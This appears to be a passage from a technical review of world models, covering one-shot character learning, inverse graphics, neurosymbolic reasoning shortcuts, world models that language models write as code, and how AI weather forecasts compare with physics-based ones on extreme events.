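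In the main test, BPL saw one image of a character from an unfamiliar alphabet and had to find the same character among 20 drawn by someone else. It chose wrongly 3.3% of the time, and people did so at most 4.5% of the time. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, compared it with neural networks given different amounts of training material:

| System | 5 alphabets | 30 alphabets | 30 alphabets plus rotated copies |
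|---|---|---|---|
| BPL | 4.0–4.3% | 3.3% | – |
| Simple convolutional network | 23.2% | 13.5% | – |
| Prototypical network | 29.3–30.8% | 13.7% | 6.0% |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | – | – | 1.5% |

Rotating each character by quarter turns produced four times as many characters. A network trained on these, and on stretched and shifted images, made fewer than half as many errors as BPL. When training was limited to five alphabets, BPL lost almost no accuracy, while the prototypical network's error rate more than doubled. Lake and colleagues think five alphabets is the fairer test, because most people know only one or a few. This is a good reason if the aim is to explain human learning, but an engineer who can easily rotate images has no reason to accept the limit.

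BPL also lost its lead on the version of the task without extra copies. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) notes that BPL had held the record for that version, and introduces a network that beat it. The network has a built-in way of comparing pairs of image parts, but nothing in its design is specific to pens or strokes.

BPL could also draw new examples of a character, which a classifier can't do. Judges asked to tell its drawings from people's were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In 2019, Lake and colleagues doubted that any neural network's drawings would pass this test, and no one had tried a single network on all five of their tasks. Removing any of the three properties from BPL made it perform worse.

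Later work helps show which hand-written parts of BPL matter. The model in *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (2020) still draws characters stroke by stroke, but neural networks learn more of the detail. The paper attributes much of BPL's accuracy in recognising characters to its hand-written rules for how strokes join, and the newer model sometimes joined strokes incorrectly in its own drawings. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) questions whether drawing programs are necessary. Its model builds characters from overlapping blobs and trains on no other alphabets, yet the new examples it generated were as convincing as BPL's. It was weaker at recognising characters, and the paper calls its performance on that task "good (albeit not excellent)".

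### Graphics run backwards

A graphics program turns a description of a scene into an image. Inverse graphics searches for the description whose image best matches what a camera recorded. In *3DP3* (2021), people specified by hand how solid objects hide one another, how they rest on surfaces and how a depth camera makes errors, and the system learned the objects' shapes from images.

The rule about surfaces shows how a written fact can replace data. Describing a loose object's position and orientation takes six numbers, three for each. If a box stands flat on a table whose position is known, it takes only three, two for the box's place on the table and one for the direction it faces. When another object hides most of the box, the camera may still record enough to determine three numbers but not six. In tests on real images, 3DP3 located objects more accurately than the neural networks its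 developers chose for comparison, and it handled unusual viewpoints and partly hidden objects better.

*Bayes3D* (2023) made the approach fast enough to run in real time and could learn a new object from a handful of views, without a neural network. Learned systems can now handle new objects too. FoundationPose, released by Nvidia researchers the same year, can locate an object it has never trained on, given a few photographs or a digital model of its shape. It can do this because it was trained on a huge collection of synthetic images. People still had to write the physics of light and solid objects into a graphics program, but they used the program to make training data instead of running it backwards to infer a scene from an image.

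### The cost of inference and the limits of the domain

Running a program backwards can take far more computing than running it forwards. Suppose 20 alarms could each be noise or come from any of three earthquakes. There are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, ways to explain them. The treaty's network records thousands of alarms a day, so NET-VISA searches for a probable explanation instead of calculating the probability of every one. It begins with one explanation, makes small changes such as adding an earthquake or reassigning an alarm, and keeps those that make the explanation more probable. The search can stop at a good explanation that is not the best one.

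Even so, a week of data took four and a half days to process on a single processor core, and keeping up with the Tohoku aftershocks required a machine with 160 cores. A neural network does most of its computing beforehand, in training. Bayes3D reduced the computation by using inference methods designed for its kind of scene, but someone has to design new methods for each new kind of program.

The larger objection is that these programs cover narrow domains. People could list nearly everything that matters for earthquake alarms, pen strokes, or solid objects on a table. A hospital ward would need a much longer list, and it would leave out any cause that nobody thought of, as the small program left out the storm. In a 2017 reply to Tenenbaum and his colleagues, Matthew Botvinick and others at DeepMind agreed that such models are valuable, but wanted machines to build their own with as little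 human engineering as possible. Language models can now write some of these programs, which may widen the range of domains they cover.

### Learning digits from their sums

Neurosymbolic systems avoid part of this work by leaving perception to a neural network. In the field's standard exercise, the system receives images of two handwritten digits and must give their sum. People write only the arithmetic. The training data include the sum for each pair of images but no labels for the individual digits.

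The network gives each image a probability of being each digit, and the written part adds up the combinations:

P(sum = s) = Σ P(first digit = i) × P(second digit = s − i)

Suppose the true sum is 5. The network gives the first image a 60% chance of being a 3 and a 40% chance of being an 8, and the second a 90% chance of being a 2 and a 10% chance of being a 7. Only 3 + 2 makes 5, so the probability of the right answer is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Training adjusts the network to raise this number, which makes it more likely to classify the images as a 3 and a 2, even though nobody has labelled either image.

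The usual version has 54,000 training examples and includes every pair of digits. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) notes that the sums then provably determine the digits. If the network reads each digit consistently, it must read a zero as 0, because two zeros sum to 0. It must then read a seven as 7, because a zero and a seven sum to 7, and the same reasoning applies to every other digit.

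### Right sums from wrong digits

With fewer kinds of pair, a network can obey the arithmetic perfectly and misread the digits. Emanuele Marconato and colleagues named this a reasoning shortcut. One of their examples, from Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, has five digits but only four sums:

0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12

Suppose the network reads a zero as some number t. The first sum then requires it to read a six as 6 − t, the second a four as 4 + t, the fourth an eight as 8 − t, and the third a two as 2 + t. Every t from 0 to 5 keeps the readings between 0 and 9:

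| t | Zero | Two | Four | Six | Eight | Answer to 0 + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 12 |

All six readings give perfect answers in training, but only the first is correct, and the others fail on 0 + 2. In Marconato's experiments, networks often learned a wrong reading, including when trained with three standard methods that repeat old examples during training on a new task.

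More images of 2 + 6 = 8 would not help, because reading the digits as 2 + t and 6 − t gives 8 for every t. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries like this one, which change the readings but leave every known answer the same. The simple machine had the same problem when efficiency and discrepancy could trade off against each other.

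The obvious remedy is to add a fact that breaks the symmetry. Here 0 + 2 = 2 is enough, since t + (2 + t) equals 2 only if t is 0. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) does this for a task with the digits 0 to 4, adding sums such as 0 + 2 = 2 and 0 + 3 = 3 to the original four.

Labelling some of the digits can also work. In Marconato's example, a few labelled zeros would determine t, and therefore every other digit. But which labels help depends on the sums. If the only sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, labelled zeros are useless, because 0 + 0 = 0 already settles how to read a zero and no sum connects 0 or 1 to the other digits. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) gets more use out of a few labels by having the network compare each new image with labelled examples, so that similar images get the same reading.

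Another remedy requires the network to keep enough information to redraw the image. This rules out readings that merge two digits, such as t = 1, where four and six both become 5, but it still allows t = 5, where the five digits stay distinct and are all wrong. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) discusses the limits of both redrawing and labelling. Marconato and others have also trained groups of networks to settle on different readings where possible, so that users can tell from disagreement within the group that the rules haven't determined the digits.

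Without such a warning, a shortcut is hard to notice. Samadi and Schuppert propose two checks for systems that combine rules with learning. One measures how much probability the learned part gives to possibilities that break the rules, and the other measures how widely that part spreads its probability. A network that confidently reads the digits with t = 1 would score zero, the best possible score, on both.

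The consequences can be worse than a wrong sum. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) considers a car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop whenever it should, so it will have perfect accuracy in training. If the same network is then used in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will fail to stop for pedestrians during emergencies.

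## World models written as code by language models

When a language model writes a world model as code, the program has variables and explicit rules, like a hand-written model, but the language model chooses the rules and can rewrite them whenever they don't match the data. Until recently, most models that people could read had been written by people. Now that a machine can write them too, the effort of writing matters less, and the hard part is checking whether the program is right.

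Computers found scientific laws long before language models existed. King describes BACON, a project in which Herbert Simon and others had a computer rediscover known laws by looking for ratios and products of measurements that stayed constant. BACON searched for equations that fitted tables of numbers, whereas a language model can write almost any kind of program and starts with what it has read about the subject.

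### Write, test, revise, plan

Suppose a player stands on a row of numbered squares, and the language model's first attempt at the rules is

```
def step(x, action, walls):
    if action == "right":
        x = x + 1
    return x
```

where x is the player's square. Testing software runs this program on every recorded move and compares the predictions with what happened. In one recorded move, the player pressed "right" on square 7 and stayed there because of a wall, but the program predicts square 8. The software sends this case back to the language model and asks for a revision. The language model might add the condition `x != 7`, or it might add `x + 1 not in walls`. Both versions reproduce the record, but only the second will work on a level where the wall is somewhere else.

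When a program passes its tests, or the budget runs out, a planner runs it on many possible sequences of actions and chooses the one with the best predicted result. If a real action then has a different result from the one predicted, the observation becomes a new test. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the language model, which writes the code, from the world model, which runs it. Planning needs no further calls to the language model, so it can be fast and use little compute.

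A usable model of a game needs several functions. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists one each for the result of an action, the legal actions, whose turn it is, the rewards and what each player can observe.

The tests can also come from stated rules instead of observations. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a program must have the right format and run without breaking conditions declared in advance, and a second language model can review it against the rules. A program that implements the rules correctly can run for thousands of steps without accumulating error, but it will lack anything the rules leave out.

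### From Sokoban to Montezuma's Revenge

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) presents one of the first systems to use this loop. In Sokoban, a 1982 puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, WorldCoder built a working model from its first 50 actions, while deep reinforcement learning systems, which train neural networks by trial and error, needed millions. WorldCoder's language model, GPT-4, had almost certainly been trained on text about Sokoban, but it solved only about 15% of the basic levels when it chose the moves directly.

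WorldCoder also requires its program to be optimistic, meaning that the planner must be able to find a route to a reward in it. If the route turns out not to exist, the failed attempt shows where the program is wrong. In small grid games, WorldCoder needed this rule to follow new instructions such as "open the door" without further practice.

In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) had language models write world models for a wider range of environments, 18 in all, including simulated robots. Their system keeps a tree of draft programs. At each step it picks a promising or little-explored draft and asks the language model to continue it or to fix a wrong prediction or a crash. They then scored a planner that used the finished program, on a scale where 0 is no better than random actions and 1 is as good as planning with the real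 environment's code. In environments where the agent chose from a fixed list of actions, 91% of the predictions made by GPT-4 Turbo's programs were correct, and the planner scored 0.81. Where actions could take any value in a range, as with a robot's motors, the figures were 40% and 0.26. Today's language models write much better code, so these figures are out of date, but the gap between the two kinds of environment is still informative.

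The planning score was usually lower than the prediction accuracy, mostly because the programs got rare endings wrong. Suppose 1,000 recorded steps include 10 that win the game, and a program's only errors are the reward and the ending on those 10. Dainese and colleagues give equal weight to the next state, the reward and whether the game ends, so this program would be 99.3% accurate, but a planner using it would find no way to win. In a simplified monster-fighting game, a program with 71% accuracy had a planning score of 0.31, and further revision raised the accuracy to 100% and the score to 1.

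Both systems assume that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, dropped this assumption by having the language model write hundreds of small programs, each covering one regularity. The system turns each program's output into probabilities and multiplies them together:

p(next) ∝ p₁(next)^θ₁ × p₂(next)^θ₂ × …

The system fits the weights θ to data and deletes programs with very low weights. Suppose one program gives a 90% chance that pressing "left" moves the player at speed 2 and a 10% chance that the player stays still. A second program, about walls, gives the reverse. The model raises each probability to the power of its program's weight, then multiplies the results for each outcome. If the first program has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 2, this gives 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 for moving and 0.1 ×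 0.9² = 0.081 for staying still. After scaling these to add up to 1, the model gives a 90% chance that the player stays still.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested their system, PoE-World, on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. After less than a minute of recorded play and at most 3,000 practice steps, PoE-World could reach the first key, which a standard reinforcement learning method failed to do in 20 million steps. Written structure again helped most when data were scarce. In Pong, the standard method overtook PoE-World after more than a million steps and finally beat the game's computer opponent by 17 points on average, while PoE-World lost to it by 12.

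A planner can tolerate many small errors in a world model if the model rules out impossible moves, such as walking through the air. PoE-World predicted the whole next scene of Montezuma's Revenge correctly only 31% of the time. Adding rules that exclude physically impossible scenes barely changed that figure but raised the number of successful plans from two out of nine to five out of nine.

### Cards that nobody shows the program

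Hidden information makes testing harder because the record omits part of the state. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write a simulator for a game from its written rules and five recorded matches. A standard search program then used the simulator to choose moves. They tried ten games, including four they invented so that no language model could have read about them. In nine of the ten, the resulting player matched or beat Gemini choosing moves itself. In the five games with nothing hidden, it played about as well as the same search program using the real game code.

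For card games, Gemini also wrote a function that guesses the hidden cards from what a player has seen. To test a guess, the system runs it through the simulator and checks whether the result matches what the player saw. If the simulator is correct, a guess that passes is possible, but the function may still guess some possibilities too often or too rarely.

Gin rummy, with its many stages of scoring, was too hard to simulate accurately. Even when the training record revealed the hidden cards, the simulator got more than a fifth of new moves wrong after 500 calls to Gemini. When the record left out hidden information, results got worse in other games too. In a bargaining game, for example, the guessing function passed every test on the five recorded matches but only 67% of tests on new ones. As with the digit sums, several hidden explanations can account for the same observations, and the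 tests don't always identify the right one.

### Games without instructions

The strongest recent results come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small grid games that an agent must play without instructions. The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. Its score, at most 100, is based on how many actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time. Most results so far are for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones and may have been in newer language models' training data.

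In *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026), writing and repairing code raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 from 1.5 to 78.4. The system counts the outcomes of each type of action on each type of object. If a key opens a door in three attempts out of six, and the game involves no chance, the world model must lack a distinction, perhaps the key's colour. The system then explores to find it. Removing these counts lowered the score by 20 points. Counting outcomes is one of the few methods in the field that can detect a missing variable, but it depends on the world being deterministic, because in a noisy world three successes in six could be luck.

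Such results don't show how much of the gain comes from having a model in code. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of an agent to test this. The first kept notes only in ordinary language, though it could still write short scripts. The second had to maintain a simulator in code. The third also received regular prompts to replace special cases with general rules, and the fourth had to reproduce every recorded frame exactly. The table gives the average scores for two OpenAI models.

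| Model and reasoning effort | Notes | Code | Code, simplified | Code, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a simulator lowered the score in three of the four settings. The full set of requirements always scored highest, sometimes narrowly, but used roughly two to three times as many resources as notes alone. Using a better language model usually helped more than any of these requirements. With the later GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, the agent with only notes completed all 183 levels and scored 96.0, while the agent with a checked simulator scored 98.8. Each figure comes from a single run through the games, so small differences mean little.

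*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) found that a more accurate simulator can go with worse play. In one version of the system, software repaired the simulator after every wrong prediction. In another, the agent playing the game decided when to ask for a simulator or a repair. Automatic repair produced much more accurate simulators but scored 83.1, compared with 88.5 when the agent decided. A simulator can reproduce every move so far without containing the goal of the game. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 then both scored 100 using the second version, and Opus 5 needed 61% fewer actions than people.

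### Scientific software and a simulated fish

Scientists can apply the same loop to measurements. In 2025, Eser Aygün and colleagues at Google described such a system in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*. A language model rewrites a program, the system scores the new version on data, and a tree search decides which version to rewrite next. The system produced 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The search selects programs only by their scores, so the winning program need not describe the process that produced the data.

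Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, tested whether the search finds real mechanisms. They used a simulated zebrafish larva, whose neural circuit they knew completely, and recorded 36 neural units while striped patterns moved past its eyes. They gave the search data from three patterns of motion and kept a fourth for testing.

Without guidance, the search found a program with almost ten times less error than established forecasting methods on the familiar patterns. It did much worse on the fourth pattern. In the real circuit, one group of neurons responds to signals from an earlier group, but the program predicted the later group's activity mostly from that same group's past activity, which works only while the stimulus stays familiar.

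The researchers then gave the search information about which connections exist, how the circuit's layers are arranged and what its inputs do, but not how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. The best program from this search did far better on the fourth pattern and recovered the signs and relative strengths of the connections. Its error in describing how neurons affect one another was over 30 times smaller. Xia's catchment model came from a similar search, in which written laws limited the changes AI agents could make.

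A few correct facts about structure therefore helped more than a free choice of programs. The test was favourable because the facts contained no mistakes and the researchers could record everything that drove the circuit. When they withheld the sensory input, even the true circuit predicted worse than a rule that activity stays at its average, so a search guided by prediction error would have rejected the correct model.

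### How much a passed test proves

A program that is wrong in a fraction ε of situations passes n independent tests with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so one that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300. If a search tries 500 such programs, about 25 of them will pass. With about 920 tests, there is less than a 5% chance that any of the 500 will pass. A 1% error rate also adds up over a long plan, because the program has only a 37% chance of getting 100 steps in a row right.

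In practice, these loops give weaker guarantees. Recorded moves resemble one another, and the language model is given the failed tests, so it can write an exception for each, like `x != 7`. Prompts to simplify are meant to prevent this. In Rodionov's experiment, they did better than plain code in three of the four settings. They made results worse in the weakest setting, perhaps because the agent was reorganising a model it had not yet got right.

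The exact test doesn't work in a noisy environment, where the same action can have different results. One wrong prediction doesn't show that the model is wrong, so the tester has to compare probabilities over many cases. This makes a small structural error as hard to detect as in the crossover example. PoE-World accommodates noise by fitting weights to the data instead of requiring every program to pass.

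In continuous worlds, a program can have the right form and still get every number slightly wrong. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) therefore first runs experiments to choose a form for the law, then fits the constants to sequences of several steps, much as engineers did for the water tanks. It beat earlier code-writing systems on four control tasks. Most of the systems described here also need something else to turn the world into symbols. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adjust their object detector by hand for each Atari game, and any object the detector misses is absent from the model.

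### When the world is already a program

Code can model a commercial video game exactly, because the game is itself a program. Hobbyists decompile some games, which means they rebuild the source code from the finished program. This task suits AI agents because software can check the result against the original.

The strictest form of decompilation requires the rebuilt source to compile to exactly the same bytes as the original. Replaying recorded moves checks only the situations that somebody has reached, whereas identical bytes guarantee the same behaviour in every situation, including levels that nobody has played, so the structural error is zero. Rivers and hospitals have no original program to compare against, so success at decompilation would be strong evidence of how well AI can write code but would reveal little about how well it can model such places.

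### Can people check the code?

People can read a model written as code, but they may not understand how it works. The unguided zebrafish program was ordinary Python, yet it made its predictions through 256 internal numbers with no clear relation to the circuit. The guided program followed the circuit's layout and was much easier to interpret. Structure that people supply can make a model easier to check as well as more accurate.

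Length is another obstacle. WorldCoder's model of Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues could point to its mistakes, such as letting the player fly. Their own model was much better but had over 4,000 lines. Each small program in it is easy to read, but the program's effect depends on the weights of the others. In the earlier example, giving both programs a weight of 1 would make moving and staying still equally likely, even though neither program had changed. Models of simpler worlds can be shorter. The agents in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) wrote about 4,400 lines of model code for 22 of the ARC-AGI-3 games, or roughly 200 lines per game.

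Software can point a reader to the doubtful parts of the code. Rodionov's agent may patch a visual detail that its rules don't explain, but the checking program reports every patch as a warning. These warnings cover only gaps that the agent has already noticed. A rule that is wrong in situations outside the record produces no warning, so a person would have to find it by reading the code and knowing something about the world that the tests didn't cover. People would have to check AI-written formal specifications for safety proofs in the same way.

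So far, claims that these models are readable rest mainly on inspection by their developers. A more demanding test would be to hide errors in a long generated model and count how many of them outside experts find.

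## Weather forecasts from equations and from data

A physics-based weather model is also a long program that nobody can check just by reading, but forecasters can compare its forecasts with the real weather every day. This makes weather one of the most thoroughly tested cases of a hand-written world model. Neural networks trained on past weather now beat the best physics-based models on most measures. The main dispute is about how well the networks forecast weather more extreme than anything in their training data.

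### How a physics-based forecast works

The usual standard of comparison is the Integrated Forecasting System, or IFS, of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It divides the atmosphere into boxes about 9 km across in 137 layers, and stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity of each box. Physical laws then determine how these values change. For the eastward wind u, the law is

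du/dt = −(1/ρ) ∂p/∂x + fv + F

where ρ is the density of the air, p is pressure, v is the northward wind and f represents the Earth's rotation. If pressure falls by 1 hPa over 100 km towards the east, the first term is 100/(1.2 × 100,000), or 0.00083 metres per second squared. In an hour, that would accelerate still air to 3 metres per second. Similar equations conserve mass and energy. The model applies them to every box, moves forward a few minutes and repeats.

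The last term, F, is the effect of turbulence and anything else too small for the grid. Many clouds are only a kilometre across, so the model has to estimate their effects from the average conditions in a box. Modellers call such an estimate a parametrization. For example, a scheme that Hilding Sundqvist and colleagues published in 1989 sets the cloudy fraction of a box to

C = 1 − √((1 − H)/(1 − H₀))

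where H is the average relative humidity and H₀ is the humidity at which clouds start to form. If H is 95% and H₀ is 80%, half the box is cloudy. If H₀ is 70%, the cloudy fraction is 59%. The formula has a physical rationale, since some parts of a box are moister than its average, but no law of physics gives the value of H₀. Modellers choose a value that makes the forecasts realistic.

Other constants can be adjusted in the same way. In slides on forecast performance, ECMWF (2026) describes retuning the constants that set how strongly trees and other tall plants resist losing water through their leaves. The new values substantially improved forecasts of surface temperature, and ECMWF plans to use them in a later version of the IFS.

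The model also needs a starting state, which comes from data assimilation. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes the method as combining a short-range forecast with observations from satellites, weather stations, aircraft and other sources. Suppose the last forecast gives 15°C for some place, with a typical error of 1°C, and a thermometer gives 17°C, with a typical error of 2°C. The best estimate x minimises

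(x − 15)²/1² + (x − 17)²/2²

which gives 15.4°C. ECMWF does this for millions of values at once. It also runs the model through a window of several hours, so that an observation at one place and time can correct the estimate at others.

| Part of the forecast | Basis |
|---|---|
| Motion, mass, heat and gas pressure | Established laws |
| Calculation on a grid | Approximation that improves as the boxes shrink |
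| Sunlight and heat radiation | Established laws, simplified for speed |
| Clouds, turbulence and water loss from plants | Physical reasoning with tuned constants |
| Starting state | Observations and a forecast, weighted by their estimated errors |

### What AI weather models learn from

A typical AI weather model takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later, then uses that prediction as the next input. It contains no equations of motion. Once trained, such models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones.

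Most AI weather models were trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis of past weather. To make a reanalysis, a centre takes one fixed version of its physics-based model and repeats data assimilation over decades of old observations. The result is a complete hourly map of the atmosphere. Where nobody took measurements, the values come largely from the model's equations. So although AI weather models learn from data, people wrote much of the physics that produced that data.

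Models trained on a reanalysis can also learn its faults. ERA5, for instance, understates the strongest winds in tropical cyclones. ECMWF is producing a replacement, ERA6, and expects the first data towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026). ECMWF is also testing an AI system that forecasts directly from observations, without a physics-based estimate of the starting state. If that system becomes as accurate as other forecasting systems, the written equations are less necessary than they now seem.

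### What forecasting centres run

ECMWF put an AI model, AIFS Single, into operation in February 2025. In July it added AIFS ENS, which produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of likely outcomes. ECMWF reports that both are more accurate than the corresponding IFS forecasts for most variables, at the surface and higher up. It also reports that the ensemble improved on the IFS by up to 25% for some variables but was worse for temperature at the 100 hPa level, about 16 km up. In ECMWF's comparison with weather station measurements, AIFS ENS was more accurate than the IFS for surface temperature throughout the 15-day forecast and for rainfall during the first half.

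The physics-based system is improving too. In 2025, errors in its ensemble forecasts of surface temperature and wind fell by 10%, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026). ECMWF upgraded both systems in 2026. The new AIFS also predicts ocean waves, and its medium-range wave forecasts are substantially better than the physical model's, according to AlphaGalileo's *Significant update to ECMWF's key forecasting systems*. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) describes an experimental version that forecasts up to six weeks ahead. The US national weather agency began running AI models in December 2025, including an ensemble that combines AI and physics-based forecasts.

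ECMWF still needs the IFS, partly because the AI models start from its estimate of the current weather. This dependence caused a fault in the first operational AIFS, whose forecasts showed blobs of rain far from any real weather system. ECMWF (2026) traced them to an upgrade of the IFS that had changed the starting values for soil moisture. Rain makes soil wet, but the network had also learned to predict rain from wet soil. It had been accurate despite this false rule about cause and effect until the upgrade changed its inputs. ECMWF corrected the starting values and retrained the network to give soil moisture less weight, which also slightly improved its scores.

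### Keeping the equations and learning the clouds

*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) describes NeuralGCM, a model developed at Google that divides written from learned parts roughly as the table does. It solves the equations for large-scale motion and adds a neural network's correction for clouds, radiation and other small-scale processes. The network works on one vertical column of air at a time and applies the same rules everywhere on Earth. Earlier hybrids often used a network trained separately, and the combined model could become unstable because small errors in one part carried into the other. Kochkov and colleagues trained the network while it ran inside the solver. They ran forecasts, compared them with ERA5, and adjusted the network to reduce errors that had built up over as long as five days.

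For forecasts of one to ten days, NeuralGCM was about as accurate as the best purely learned models of the time. Its ensemble version, with grid boxes about 140 km across, had lower errors than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for most variables, even though ECMWF used a far finer grid. Writing the equations of motion by hand therefore reduced accuracy little, if at all, and the hand-tuned approximations were the part worth replacing.

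NeuralGCM's greater advantage over purely learned models was its stability in long runs. Given real sea temperatures, a low-resolution version could simulate 40 years of weather and follow the observed rise in global temperature. But only 22 of 37 such runs stayed stable to the end, whereas a traditional climate model would normally complete them all. NeuralGCM also responded plausibly when the researchers warmed the sea by 1 or 2°C, but not when they warmed it by 4°C. Although the equations of motion still hold in a warmer world, the network learned its rules for clouds from the present climate.

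### Training without the strongest storms

By 2025, researchers had found several kinds of extreme weather that AI models predicted poorly. Pangu-Weather, an early AI model from Huawei, forecast the paths of tropical cyclones better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on typhoons that turned suddenly (*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons*, 2025). Such comparisons can't show whether a model did poorly because the events are rare or because it has other weaknesses.

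Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained two versions of Nvidia's FourCastNet, one on ERA5 data from 1979–2015 and one on the same data without any sample that contained a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above. They tested both versions on 20 Category 5 storms from later years, in which the central pressure fell below 970 hPa. Lower pressure means a stronger storm.

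The network trained on all the data forecast the storms fairly well. The one trained without strong cyclones had no tropical pressures below 988 hPa in its training data, and its forecasts barely went below 980 hPa. When it started from a storm that was already very strong, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Removing the same number of other samples instead did no harm, so the smaller amount of data was not the cause. A forecaster could not have spotted the problem from the usual scores, because both networks were equally good at predicting global weather and the storms' paths.

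A third version was trained without strong cyclones from the western Pacific only, and a fourth without those from the North Atlantic only. In the ocean whose strong cyclones were left out, both did much better than the network trained on no strong cyclones. A network can evidently apply what it learned from a storm in one ocean to a similar storm in another. Storms outside the tropics, which can have equally low pressure but work differently, didn't help.

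Sun and colleagues expected other AI models to fail in the same way, but they tested only FourCastNet, which took little enough computing power to train 25 times. They also doubted that adding physical constraints would solve the problem. Wind and pressure in a real cyclone are in a known balance, and the successful network's forecasts violated it about as badly as the unsuccessful network's.

### Record heat, cold and wind

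Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested a much larger set of events in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (April 2026). They counted a record whenever the temperature or wind at a point on land went beyond anything in ERA5 for that place and month from 1979 to 2017. Counting each point and time separately, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020.

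Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast. Most of the AI models forecast average weather better than HRES did, but HRES was better on all three kinds of record at nearly every lead time. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke a record, as though their forecasts could not go far beyond the previous record. They argued that physical laws let a model forecast conditions beyond those in past weather, while the neural networks mostly interpolate between examples.

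These AI models were all deterministic and gave a single value for each place and time. GraphCast's training penalised squared errors, which makes the average of the possible outcomes the best forecast, while Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained on absolute errors, which makes it the median. Suppose the record is 40°C, and tomorrow has an 80% chance of a 36°C high and a 20% chance of a 41°C high. The average is 37°C and the median is 36°C, so a network that perfectly minimised either kind of error would never forecast a record on such days, although one in five of those days would set one.

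Testing only on days when a record fell also rewards people for always predicting extremes, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. On those days, a network that forecasts the average has a squared error of 16, while someone who always forecasts 41°C has an error of zero. Over all days, the network's average squared error is 4 and the other forecaster's is 20.

The difference between an average and a single physical run does not alone explain HRES's lead over GraphCast. A run that gave 41°C on a random fifth of such days would have an average squared error of 20 on the record days, worse than the network's 16. To beat such a network, HRES must be biased towards extremes, contain more information about them, or be scored in an easier comparison.

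Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and included checks that also counted false alarms, and HRES still scored better. Other researchers then adjusted each model's forecasts statistically, so that the comparison measured only the information in them. With this method, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found GraphCast and FuXi more informative than HRES about extremes in most settings.

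In October 2026, Zhang joined some of these researchers in a direct comparison of the scoring methods. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, applied several scores to the same forecasts of records on land in 2022. HRES generally did best when only observed records counted. Under a score that also penalised false alarms, Microsoft's Aurora generally did best and HRES did worst at longer ranges. The errors of the two models were of opposite kinds:

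| Records | Model | Share of records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% | 0.95 |
| Cold | Aurora | 65% | 22% | 0.45 |
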